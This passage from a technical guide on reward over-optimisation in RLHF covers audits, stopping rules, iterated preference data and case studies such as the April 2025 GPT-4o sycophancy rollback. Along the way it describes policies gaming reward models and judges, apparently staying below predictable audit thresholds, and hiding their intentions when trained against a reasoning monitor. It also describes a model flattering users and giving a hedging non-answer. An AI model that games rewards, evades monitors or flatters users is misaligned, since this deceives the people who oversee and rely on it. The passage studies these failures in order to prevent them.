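| Cross-family ensemble | 0 | 61.4% | 0.22 | 728 |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. Across the three audit rates, the win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the gain came between 2% and 5%, so auditing 20% of samples would be hard to justify if each audit is expensive. Fines also seem to matter, because audits without them added only 1.4 points.

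Rare audits may have failed because a fine of 25 on one response in a batch dominates that step's update. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits, compared with −7.5 with 20%. An algorithm that limits extreme advantages might narrow the difference between rare and frequent audits.

Two common safeguards, a length penalty and a reward model ensemble, did worse than no audit. The researchers had tuned the length penalty in 150-step pilots to keep responses close to their original length, but by step 600 it had cut them to 152 tokens. The ensemble took the lower of the scores from a Qwen and a Llama reward model, and it produced very long answers. Its gold reward was slightly higher than without audits (1.78 compared with 1.67), so the evidence that it did worse comes from the judges. Each safeguard was tested in only two runs.

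Targeted audits checked a response whenever the Qwen reward model scored it well above the Llama one. They gave the best result of any partial audit, but per audit they were no more effective than random ones. The audit rate was also harder to control. It rose from a planned 5% to 8.2% because the two reward models' scores diverged further as the policy changed.

A policy may also learn to stay below a predictable audit threshold. With targeted audits, the number of responses just below the threshold was 3.7% higher than a smooth curve would predict. With random audits, which have no such threshold, the excess was 0.1%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points, so this is only preliminary evidence of the behaviour. Random selection avoids the problem without requiring extra resources.

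Audits need an automatic measure of quality. Auditing 5% of the responses in a 600-step run takes about 15,000 judgements, and each must be ready before the next update. People can't work that fast, but a larger reward model can, and so can an automated judge that is slower than the reward model used in training.

### A rule for ending the run

A team should write its stopping rule before the run starts, while it has no result to defend. The rule uses much the same measures as the pilot but sets limits on them. The limits below suit a setup like that of Wang, Du and colleagues, with scores in standard deviations. Other teams should set their own from the variation between pilot runs.

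| Measure | How often | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| Independent score on 500 held-out prompts | Every 10 steps | A smoothed fall of 0.1 from the peak, or a sudden fall of 0.3 |
| Independent gain as a share of proxy gain | Each time the proxy reward has risen by 0.5 | Less than a quarter, twice in a row |
| Rates of invented details, refusals and cut-off answers | Every 10 steps | Any rate above the limit set beforehand |
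| Blind comparison with the last approved checkpoint, by people or a judge from another family | Every 100 steps, and whenever the run leaves the range of KL divergence or proxy reward that the pilot covered | The newer checkpoint wins fewer than half |

Smoothing matters because the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates quality. Wang, Du and colleagues simulated runs in which quality never fell, and the final score was still 0.09 below the raw peak on average. A limit of 0.1 on the drop from the peak would therefore often have ended a healthy run. They reduced the false drop to 0.02 by averaging groups of three scores taken 50 steps apart.

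Suppose that between two checkpoints the proxy reward rises from 1.5 to 2.0 and the independent score rises from 1.1 to 1.2. The capture index for the whole run rises only from 0.27 to 0.40, but for this interval alone it is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8, so only a fifth of the new reward reflects better quality.

That is below the limit of a quarter, but one such interval is weak evidence. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the average over 500 prompts has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the true gain could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19, or 2% to 38% of the proxy gain. A blind comparison on 500 prompts wouldn't be precise enough either. The newer checkpoint's true win rate would be about 54%, which a judge that is right 85% of the time would report as about 53%, and the margin of error would be more than 4 points.

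So the run continues for another interval. Suppose the proxy reward rises by 0.5 again and the independent score rises by 0.02. Over both intervals, the independent score has then risen by 0.12 and the proxy reward by 1.0. With the same margin of error, between 3% and 21% of the proxy gain is real. That whole range is now below a quarter, so the run ends. If the independent score had instead risen by 0.3 in the second interval, the first interval's result was probably noise, and the run could continue.

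This rule can end a run while quality is still improving slowly, but the loss is usually small so near the peak. Continuing uses more compute and can also reinforce bad behaviour, because reward that isn't backed by the independent score may come from behaviour that score misses, such as the invented details in the earlier experiments. Teams should set the limit higher than a quarter for a model that gives medical advice, and can set it lower for one that writes slogans.

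Held-out prompts can miss rare exploits, so the team should also check the training samples. Wang, Du and colleagues scored 10% of their training samples with the gold model but didn't use those scores in the reward. In the first 100 steps, that is about 5,100 responses, which would contain roughly eight cases of a behaviour as rare as Prime Intellect's "Tuesday". Reading the responses whose proxy and independent scores differ most is the quickest way to find such cases.

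Signals from inside the policy can prompt an extra check. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe work by Miao and colleagues in which activations in the policy's last layer shrank sharply as reward hacking began. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs, the policy's gradient grew when reward hacking began. These signals take little compute to track, but they don't measure quality, so the other checks are still needed when the signals look normal.

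### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Adding the independent score to the reward once it stops rising would train the policy to raise that score too, including where the score is wrong. A rise would then no longer be independent evidence that the answers had improved.

In the audit experiment, for example, policies with 20% random audits reached a higher gold reward (1.90) than those with targeted audits (1.67). But the judges, which had played no part in training, preferred the targeted policies' responses more often (73.1% compared with 71.4%). Wang, Du and colleagues had expected the gold reward to stop being neutral, so they had made the judges' verdict their main measure. They also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training against a monitor that read a model's reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions.

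A team that wants audits needs a separate monitoring score from a model that neither supplies rewards nor labels the preference data. Even this score loses some independence when the team uses it to make decisions. If the team saves 60 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score, it has applied a mild form of best-of-60 selection against that score. The team should therefore confirm the chosen checkpoint's quality on new prompts, using people or a judge that had no part in the choice.

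## When should training pause for new preference data?

When a stopping rule ends a run, the team can keep the best checkpoint or collect new comparisons and train further. New comparisons are worth collecting if the reward model has become less accurate on the responses the policy now produces. They won't help if the problem is the labels.

### Why accuracy falls as the policy moves

The reward model stays the same throughout a run, but the responses it scores change. In the earlier length example, a straight-line reward model fitted to answers of 50 to 150 words added 0.75 points for every extra hundred words, although quality peaked at 400. Suppose the policy writes about 400 words. Labelers who compare a 350-word answer with a 450-word one will find them equally good, so a line fitted to such comparisons is flat and longer answers no longer get more reward. If the policy has reached 600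 words, a line fitted to comparisons around that length slopes down by 0.5 points per hundred words, and training against it shortens the answers.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the same problem affects any reward model too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. Even with unlimited labels, such a model learns the best fit to the responses in its data, which is generally not the best fit to a later policy's responses. A more flexible reward model is less affected, but it still has few labels for the kinds of responses the policy now produces.

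The direct remedy is to sample pairs from the current policy, have people compare them, and retrain the reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) is an early example of doing this regularly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) write in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that Bai and colleagues did so because their reward models were unreliable at high scores, where they had little data.

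### What several rounds should add

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates the benefit from its reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the team splits the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together gain

$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

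The rounds therefore add βd log k, which is about 0.55 when β is 0.1 and d and k are both 4. If α is 0.6, four short rounds gain 2.40 in total, compared with 1.85 for one long run, because each short round stays on the steep early part of the curve. The α term is the same in both cases, so new rounds don't recover what the team loses to ordinary noise in the scores.

The estimate rests on two assumptions:

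- Alpha and beta stay the same in every round.
- Distances add up across rounds. Four rounds of 1 nat each would then take the policy 16 nats from where it began.

Under the formula, each doubling of k adds another 0.28 in this example, no matter how large k gets. That can't be right, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once rounds became too short. They left both assumptions for later work to test.

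### Four rounds in practice

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of labelling and training, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm prompts, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against that reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

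One experiment tested three ways to use the preference comparisons: keep only the latest 1,000, sample 1,000 from all rounds so far, or pool them all. In the first round, gold reward turned negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, all three methods kept it positive in that range. Pooling did best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats.

Results from the two methods that kept the dataset at 1,000 comparisons are good evidence that fresh responses help by themselves, since the reward model had no more labels than in the first round. The evidence for pooling is less clear because pooling also quadruples the data by the fourth round. No method used all 4,000 comparisons in the first round, so a larger initial dataset might have produced part of the same gain.

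Combining the reward models from different rounds was a poor substitute for combining their data. Averaging the models' scores or weights gave no clear improvement over using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging scores came close to pooling the data by the fourth round, but it requires running every past reward model during training.

Restarting each round's policy from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's final policy, the policy couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation, and average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's responses had become too uniform for further training to find better ones.

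They also tried starting from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights. These policies improved steadily but didn't catch up with the restarted ones, and the method couldn't recover runs that had badly over-optimised.

Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the last, and that approach did worst here. The formula also predicts losses from rounds that run far past their peak, and these rounds were long enough to over-optimise, so the result doesn't cleanly refute it. The restarted runs do contradict the assumption that alpha and beta stay constant. Constant values would have given every restarted round the same curve, but the curves rose from round to round. For most methods the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The formula is a reason to expect some benefit from new rounds, but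 it isn't a sound basis for setting a labelling budget.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to keep the reward model accurate without new labels. They retrain it on the old comparisons, with more weight on pairs that the current policy is relatively likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1|x)\,\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the reference policy to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 6. With enough data, the weighted loss matches the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy, but weighting a limited dataset can't make up for comparisons that nobody collected. In the length example, putting nearly all the weight on the longest answers lowers the line's slope from 0.75 to about 0.63, but the correct slope at 400 words is zero.

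One study retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and also moved the KL penalty's reference to the current policy. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs and judged how often the final policies beat reference responses.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
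| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano instead supplied both the labels and the verdicts, retraining twice raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

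In a test with one seed, about two-thirds of the full method's gain over ordinary PPO came from moving the reference (the reference reset described in the previous section). Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the moved reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%.

The weights may not explain the rest. Probability ratios for whole responses vary enormously, so the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001. A pair that has become e⁴⁰ times less likely still has a weight of 0.96, compared with 1 for an unchanged pair. The ablations don't include retraining the reward model without the weights, which would show whether the weights matter. In a two-dimensional toy problem with the full weights, the method did bring the policy close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled.

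Retraining the reward model after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave worse results than waiting for 100,000. A likely reason is that PPO's critic has to learn to predict each new reward model's scores, and its estimates were poor for roughly the first 20,000 samples. The formula for k rounds doesn't include this practical limit on the number of rounds. RLOO and GRPO have no critic, so shorter rounds may work with them.

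Labelling new responses automatically is a riskier shortcut. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a rival method that groups a policy's new responses by meaning and labels one from the largest group as preferred. It did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests. Online DPO labels new responses with the existing reward model, so it can't correct that model's mistakes either.

### When the policy shapes its own training data

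In repeated rounds, the policy writes the responses that the next reward model learns from. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that this gives each policy update two effects on later reward:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^{*}}{d\theta}$$

θ is the policy's parameters, φ is the reward model's, and φ\* is the reward model's parameters after retraining. J is the KL-penalised reward, and F is its value once the reward model has adapted to the policy. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, accounts for how the policy's responses change the next reward model.

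PPO and similar algorithms leave out the second term, so the policy moves towards whatever the current reward model overrates. By the time new labels correct that error, the policy may have moved on to another. Alignment collapse is the name for the case where this cycle keeps the policy away from good answers.

The length example can produce such a cycle if the team refits a straight line to only the latest answers. After a long round of training, the answers are far too long, so the new line gives shorter answers a higher reward. After another long round, the answers are far too short, and the next line gives longer answers a higher reward again.

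Gauthier and colleagues found a similar failure in a simulation with ten-dimensional actions and a small neural network as the reward model. The network learned from only the latest 50 samples. The policy first approached the best action, then drifted away. This collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger model substantially improved ordinary training.

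Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward. In its simplest form, the corrected reward is

$$r - \gamma\,(r - U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$$

U is true quality, γ sets the strength of the correction, and the last factor measures how easily retraining can change the score. Suppose γ is 1 and that factor is 0.5. A response with a score of 2 and a true quality of 0.5 drops to 1.25. Another with a score of 1.6 and a true quality of 1.8 rises to 1.7, so it now ranks above the first.

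True quality is unknown in practice, so a second version uses the changes in the reward model's scores from the last retraining. If retraining lowered a response's score, the method reduces that response's reward further, on the assumption that the reward model still overrates it.

In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, the version with access to the labelling model's preferences won 63.2% of decided comparisons against ordinary repeated training. The practical version won 54.6%, and 374 of its 817 comparisons were ties. Its one-sided p-value was 0.029, or about 0.057 in a two-sided test. These win rates don't show whether ordinary training made the policy worse than it was at the start, so the evidence for collapse comes mainly from the simulations. The researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, which limited its capacity to correct itself.

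The method also depends on labels that reflect true quality. If labelers overrate confident wrong answers, new labels will reinforce the reward model's high scores for them, and the correction may even favour such answers. For now, there is better evidence for guarding against these cycles by pooling comparisons, using a sufficiently large reward model and restarting from the supervised model.

### Signs that a refresh is due

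The clearest sign that training should pause is a fall in the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses. The team can sample 400 pairs of responses from the latest checkpoint, have labelers choose the better response in each pair, and count how often the reward model agrees. If accuracy was 70% on 400 pairs from the starting policy and is now 60%, the fall is about three times its standard error. With samples of this size, a fall of 5 points could easily be chance.

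The reward model's accuracy can also fall because the policy's responses have become more alike, which makes the pairs harder for people to judge too. The team can check this by having two labelers compare each pair. If the labelers' agreement has dropped as much as the reward model's accuracy, new labels may help less than the fall in accuracy suggests. Either way, the team can add the labels from this check to the next training set.

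A team can measure disagreement within an ensemble without collecting new human labels. It trains several reward models on the same comparisons and measures how far their standardised scores differ, first on the starting policy's responses and then on the current policy's. A clear rise, like the one in Wang, Du and colleagues' audit experiment, suggests that the reward models are now extrapolating beyond their training data. Low disagreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because reward models often share errors. The experiments here also used ensembles as rewards, not to decide when to collect new data.

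The third sign is a widening gap between the proxy reward and an independent score. If the independent score has risen half as fast as the proxy from the start, ordinary noise may explain the difference, and a larger reward model or more labels of any kind could help. If it rises half as fast early in the run but only a tenth as fast later, drift is more likely. Averages can hide part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues found that the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, so the team should also compare the two scores on the highest-scoring responses.

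The team can run the ensemble and the independent score throughout training, and do the labelled check only when either one changes. If the reward model is still accurate on current pairs but the independent score has stalled, the labelers' preferences don't match what the independent score measures as quality. Experts should decide which is the better guide to quality before the team buys more comparisons.

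### New labels or more training

Larger policies cost much more to train, but the cost of preference labels depends little on policy size. Ackermann and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 507 minutes on eight GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost about $135, so 1,000 new comparisons at $1 each would cost as much as about seven such runs. Stiennon and colleagues used 320 GPU-days for a 6.7-billion-parameter model, which would cost about $15,400 at the same rate, and 1,000 comparisons would add less than 7%. If experts charged $20 per label, 1,000 labels would cost more than either run.

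A team with a small model should first try reweighting or a reference reset, which are cheaper than collecting new preference data. Two rounds of reweighting lengthened the whole process by 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes, and a reference reset needs no extra reward model. With a large model, 1,000 ordinary comparisons cost little relative to the training they could improve. Continuing to train against the old reward model saves nothing once the independent score is flat.

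Restarting from the supervised model means repeating the policy training each round. If that takes too much time or compute, the team can continue from a checkpoint saved well before the independent score peaked, which avoids starting from an over-optimised policy. The team can also have labelers compare samples from that checkpoint while the first run is still going, so training doesn't have to wait for the labels.

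A team with a fixed labelling budget should hold some of it back for later rounds, because a reward model trained on 1,000 fresh comparisons did better than one trained on 1,000 from the starting policy. Two or three rounds are a sensible initial plan. If a new round improves the reward model's accuracy on current responses but the answers are no better in blind comparisons, the team should stop buying labels.

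## What happened when developers optimised against learned rewards?

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT is the strongest published case for optimising a language model against a learned reward. The best-known failure is the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Other developers now limit how long they train against learned preferences, or keep them out of reinforcement learning.

### InstructGPT's gains and losses

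*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers to prompts, which came mostly from customers.

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied for each |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | A written answer |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
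| PPO | about 31,000 | Nothing |

Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so there were far more pairs than prompts. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this. A team that reports how many comparisons it has should also report how many prompts they cover.

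The 6-billion-parameter reward model predicted the choices of the labelers it learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. For a team deciding whether to add reinforcement learning, the supervised model is the more relevant baseline, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to it about 73% of the time. The test prompts came from customers who weren't in the training data, and labelers who had supplied no training data gave similar verdicts. This is good evidence that training with human comparisons and PPO improved on supervised fine-tuning alone. The results don't show how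 much of the gain best-of-n would have delivered, and they include no comparison with DPO, which didn't exist yet.

PPO also made the model worse at standard tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
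| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results when the researchers added an ordinary pretraining update at each step to raise the probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. This recovered most of the losses and barely changed labelers' preferences, but it doubled the training time. Without examples in the prompt, the final model still scored lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 (59.9 versus 64.3).

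A stronger KL penalty didn't work as a substitute. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty weight on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 2, a hundred times its usual value, but scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the learned reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two policies only on responses to the training prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts don't use. A team should therefore test skills outside its preference data even if the KL divergence stays low.

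The same paper is one of the few to report human ratings of policies trained with different penalty weights. Labelers gave the best ratings to policies trained with weights of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings to those trained with no penalty or a weight of 2. This supports a modest penalty, but it doesn't settle whether the penalty does more than early stopping would, since the policy without one may have been trained for too long by the time people rated it.

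Training the largest model with PPO took about 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI chose the final checkpoints using people's ratings rather than the learned reward.

Some faults came from the labels. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility, which taught the reward model to favour hedging.

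### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By 2025, OpenAI was training ChatGPT's models against several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

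The model that combined the changes flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward based on these ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

Changes that pass tests individually can fail when combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals score the flattering one higher by 0.3 and 0.2. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and beta is 0.05.

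| Signals in use | Honest answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward and first new signal | 0.1 | 12% |
| Main reward and second new signal | 0.2 | 2% |
| All three | −0.1 | 88% |

Only a test of the combined model would reveal the problem. OpenAI tested that model, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy.

| Evidence before launch | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
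|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured ratings, preferences and usage |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | They had no specific failure to report |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Their impressions conflicted with the favourable numbers, and OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

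The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night, to reduce the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted earlier that week, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, since people can stay satisfied for months with an assistant that agrees with their mistakes.

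### What would have stopped the release

A larger A/B test would probably not have been enough, because the test partly measured the proxy reward again. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward came from the same kind of ratings. A policy that had learned to earn good ratings should therefore do well on the test whether or not its answers were better.

The missing evidence was a direct test of sycophancy on the combined model. For example, a team can write 300 prompts in which the user states a false belief or a risky plan, and count how often the old and new models endorse it. If the rate rises from 20% to 35%, the difference is about four times its standard error. Such a test takes days at most. The team also needs to set a limit in advance, because otherwise a good A/B result can outweigh the test, as it outweighed the testers' judgement.

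The testers' impressions were weaker evidence, but unease is a good reason to delay a launch. Cancelling a launch over any vague unease would block many good models. During a delay, the team can ask testers for the conversations that bothered them, look for what those conversations have in common and write a test for it.

OpenAI's new launch criteria make this kind of delay possible. The company said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to:

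- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process
- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight
- offer some updates first to users who volunteer to test them
- announce small updates and list their known limitations.

A more accurate reward model wouldn't have prevented this failure, because the error was in what the ratings measured and how much weight they had.

### Why DeepSeek kept preference rewards for the end

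The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly with rules that check answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two stages of reinforcement learning. The second lasted 1,700 steps and used learned preference rewards only in the last 400. They explain that more steps with those rewards "may lead to reward hacking".

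Two reward models supplied the preference scores. The researchers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of by people. It judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses to make the reward model less likely to favour longer ones. They trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

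The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, which reduced its interference with the reasoning that came before. The safety model scored both the reasoning and the answer.

Keeping only clear pairs removes noisy labels, but it also leaves the reward model untrained on close calls. GRPO uses that model to compare responses from a single policy, many of which are close in quality.

The table shows scores before and after each stage of reinforcement learning. Between the two stages, the researchers ran another round of supervised fine-tuning.

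| Test | First stage, mainly reasoning | Second stage, with preference rewards at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (judged preference) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (judged preference) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.7 → 72.0 | 78.1 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| C-SimpleQA (facts, in Chinese) | 58.8 → 64.2 | 66.9 → 63.7 |

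The preference scores rose much more in the second stage, so the learned rewards probably produced much of that gain. But the last 400 steps also introduced general instruction data, and these results don't separate the effects of the two changes. DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs with a prompt in ArenaHard's format, so the reward model may have learned that test's criteria in particular. The large gain on AlpacaEval is therefore somewhat better evidence of a general improvement.

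A limit of 400 steps may not be safe for other teams. If the second stage kept the first stage's batch size of 512 responses, its 400 steps used about 205,000 responses, two-thirds as many as the 600-step runs by Wang, Du and colleagues. Some of the 205,000 were responses to reasoning problems, so fewer than that would have received a preference score.

Guo and colleagues concluded from their experience that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. They regard longer reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing as an unsolved problem. For tasks without a reliable reward, they used supervised data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

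### Leaving the learned reward out of reinforcement learning

The open Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 recipes, from the Allen Institute for AI, train on preferences with DPO and then run reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This lets a team run the reinforcement learning stage for a long time without optimising a learned preference score. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, by contrast, used a very large learned reward model in one of its reinforcement learning stages.

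Skipping reinforcement learning against a learned reward may lower scores on standard tests only slightly. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, the best PPO run against a learned reward beat a DPO version of the same Tulu model by only 0.4 points on average. This comparison is weaker evidence about open-ended answers, where DeepSeek saw its largest gains.

The order of training stages also matters. DeepSeek's ArenaHard score fell by almost 4 points during its first stage, which concentrated on reasoning. A team that trains on preferences first and then on verifiable rewards should repeat its preference tests at the end, in case the second stage has undone some of the first.

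### Judges and rubrics are still learned rewards

Many developers now get rewards from a generative judge, or from a judge model that scores each response against a rubric (a written list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effects").

Both seem closer to a check than a learned preference score is, but a trained model still decides the reward, and a policy can learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and a policy's answers meet six. For each of the other four, the policy adds a vague sentence on the subject, and the judge wrongly accepts such sentences 30% of the time. The average score rises from 6 to 7.2, although the answers still meet only six criteria. Training then reinforces the vague sentences that the judge accepts most often.

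Developers may use a learned reward even when the correct answer is known. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a system that used rules wherever possible, such as a required answer format for mathematics and test cases for code. When the correct answer was free-form text, a reward model checked whether the response matched it. The same model scored creative writing, which has no correct answer. To make reward hacking less likely, the model's training data included both the reward and the reasoning behind it.

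The first of those tasks is easier than the second because the model has something to compare the response with, but it can still fail. The judge in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment also had the correct answers, yet policies fooled it with extra brackets and HTML tags.

Rubrics make errors easier to find. An expert can take 400 criteria that the judge has credited, check each against the response and calculate the share credited wrongly. If that share is higher for a later checkpoint than for the starting policy, the policy is probably exploiting the judge. An ordinary reward model gives only a single score, such as 1.7, so the expert has nothing as specific to check. But a rubric can omit something important, and grading every criterion correctly would not reveal the omission.

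### A programmed reward with the same failure

Replacing the learned reward with code doesn't remove the problem either. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. The reward was a weighted sum of five programmed terms: word overlap with the correct answer, a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

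At step 500, the policy gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of held-out questions on average. At step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50 and the policy appeared to be using its sources well, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. By step 1,302, the run had collapsed. Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting off long responses and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

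The sum paid for good search behaviour whether or not the answer was right. Suppose a wrong answer earns 0 for correctness and 0.5 for behaviour, while a partly correct one earns 0.4 and 0. The wrong answer gets the higher reward. Verma's solution was to multiply the behaviour terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

$$\text{reward} = F + \frac{F}{1+e^{-F}} \times \text{behaviour}$$

F is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. In the example, the wrong answer now gets 0 and the partly correct one still gets 0.4.

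A run that rewarded only correctness, using the overlap term, also collapsed, by about step 600, with the policy making large numbers of useless searches. The gate is limited too, because if nearly every answer is wrong, it stays closed and the policy learns nothing from the behaviour terms.

The evidence for the original failure has gaps. Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. Some of the book's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset, too few to detect a 7-point fall on any single dataset. The later collapse makes the fall more believable, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

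Verma recommends reinforcement learning only if a program can check the outcome, the task depends on judgement or strategy, and the team either wants to exceed its demonstrations or lacks good ones. Otherwise, Verma advises staying with supervised fine-tuning. These conditions suit the book's subject, verifiable rewards on one to eight GPUs, but requiring a program to check the outcome is too strict as a general rule. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of InstructGPT's reward-model prompts, and labelers clearly preferred the trained model even though no program could have checked those answers.

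Even with a reliable check, reinforcement learning may not help much. In Verma's measurements, it raised first-attempt accuracy by about 2 points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about 3 points. A team that can run the check when it serves answers, and can generate many samples per problem, might do better using best-of-n with the original model.

### What the published accounts leave out

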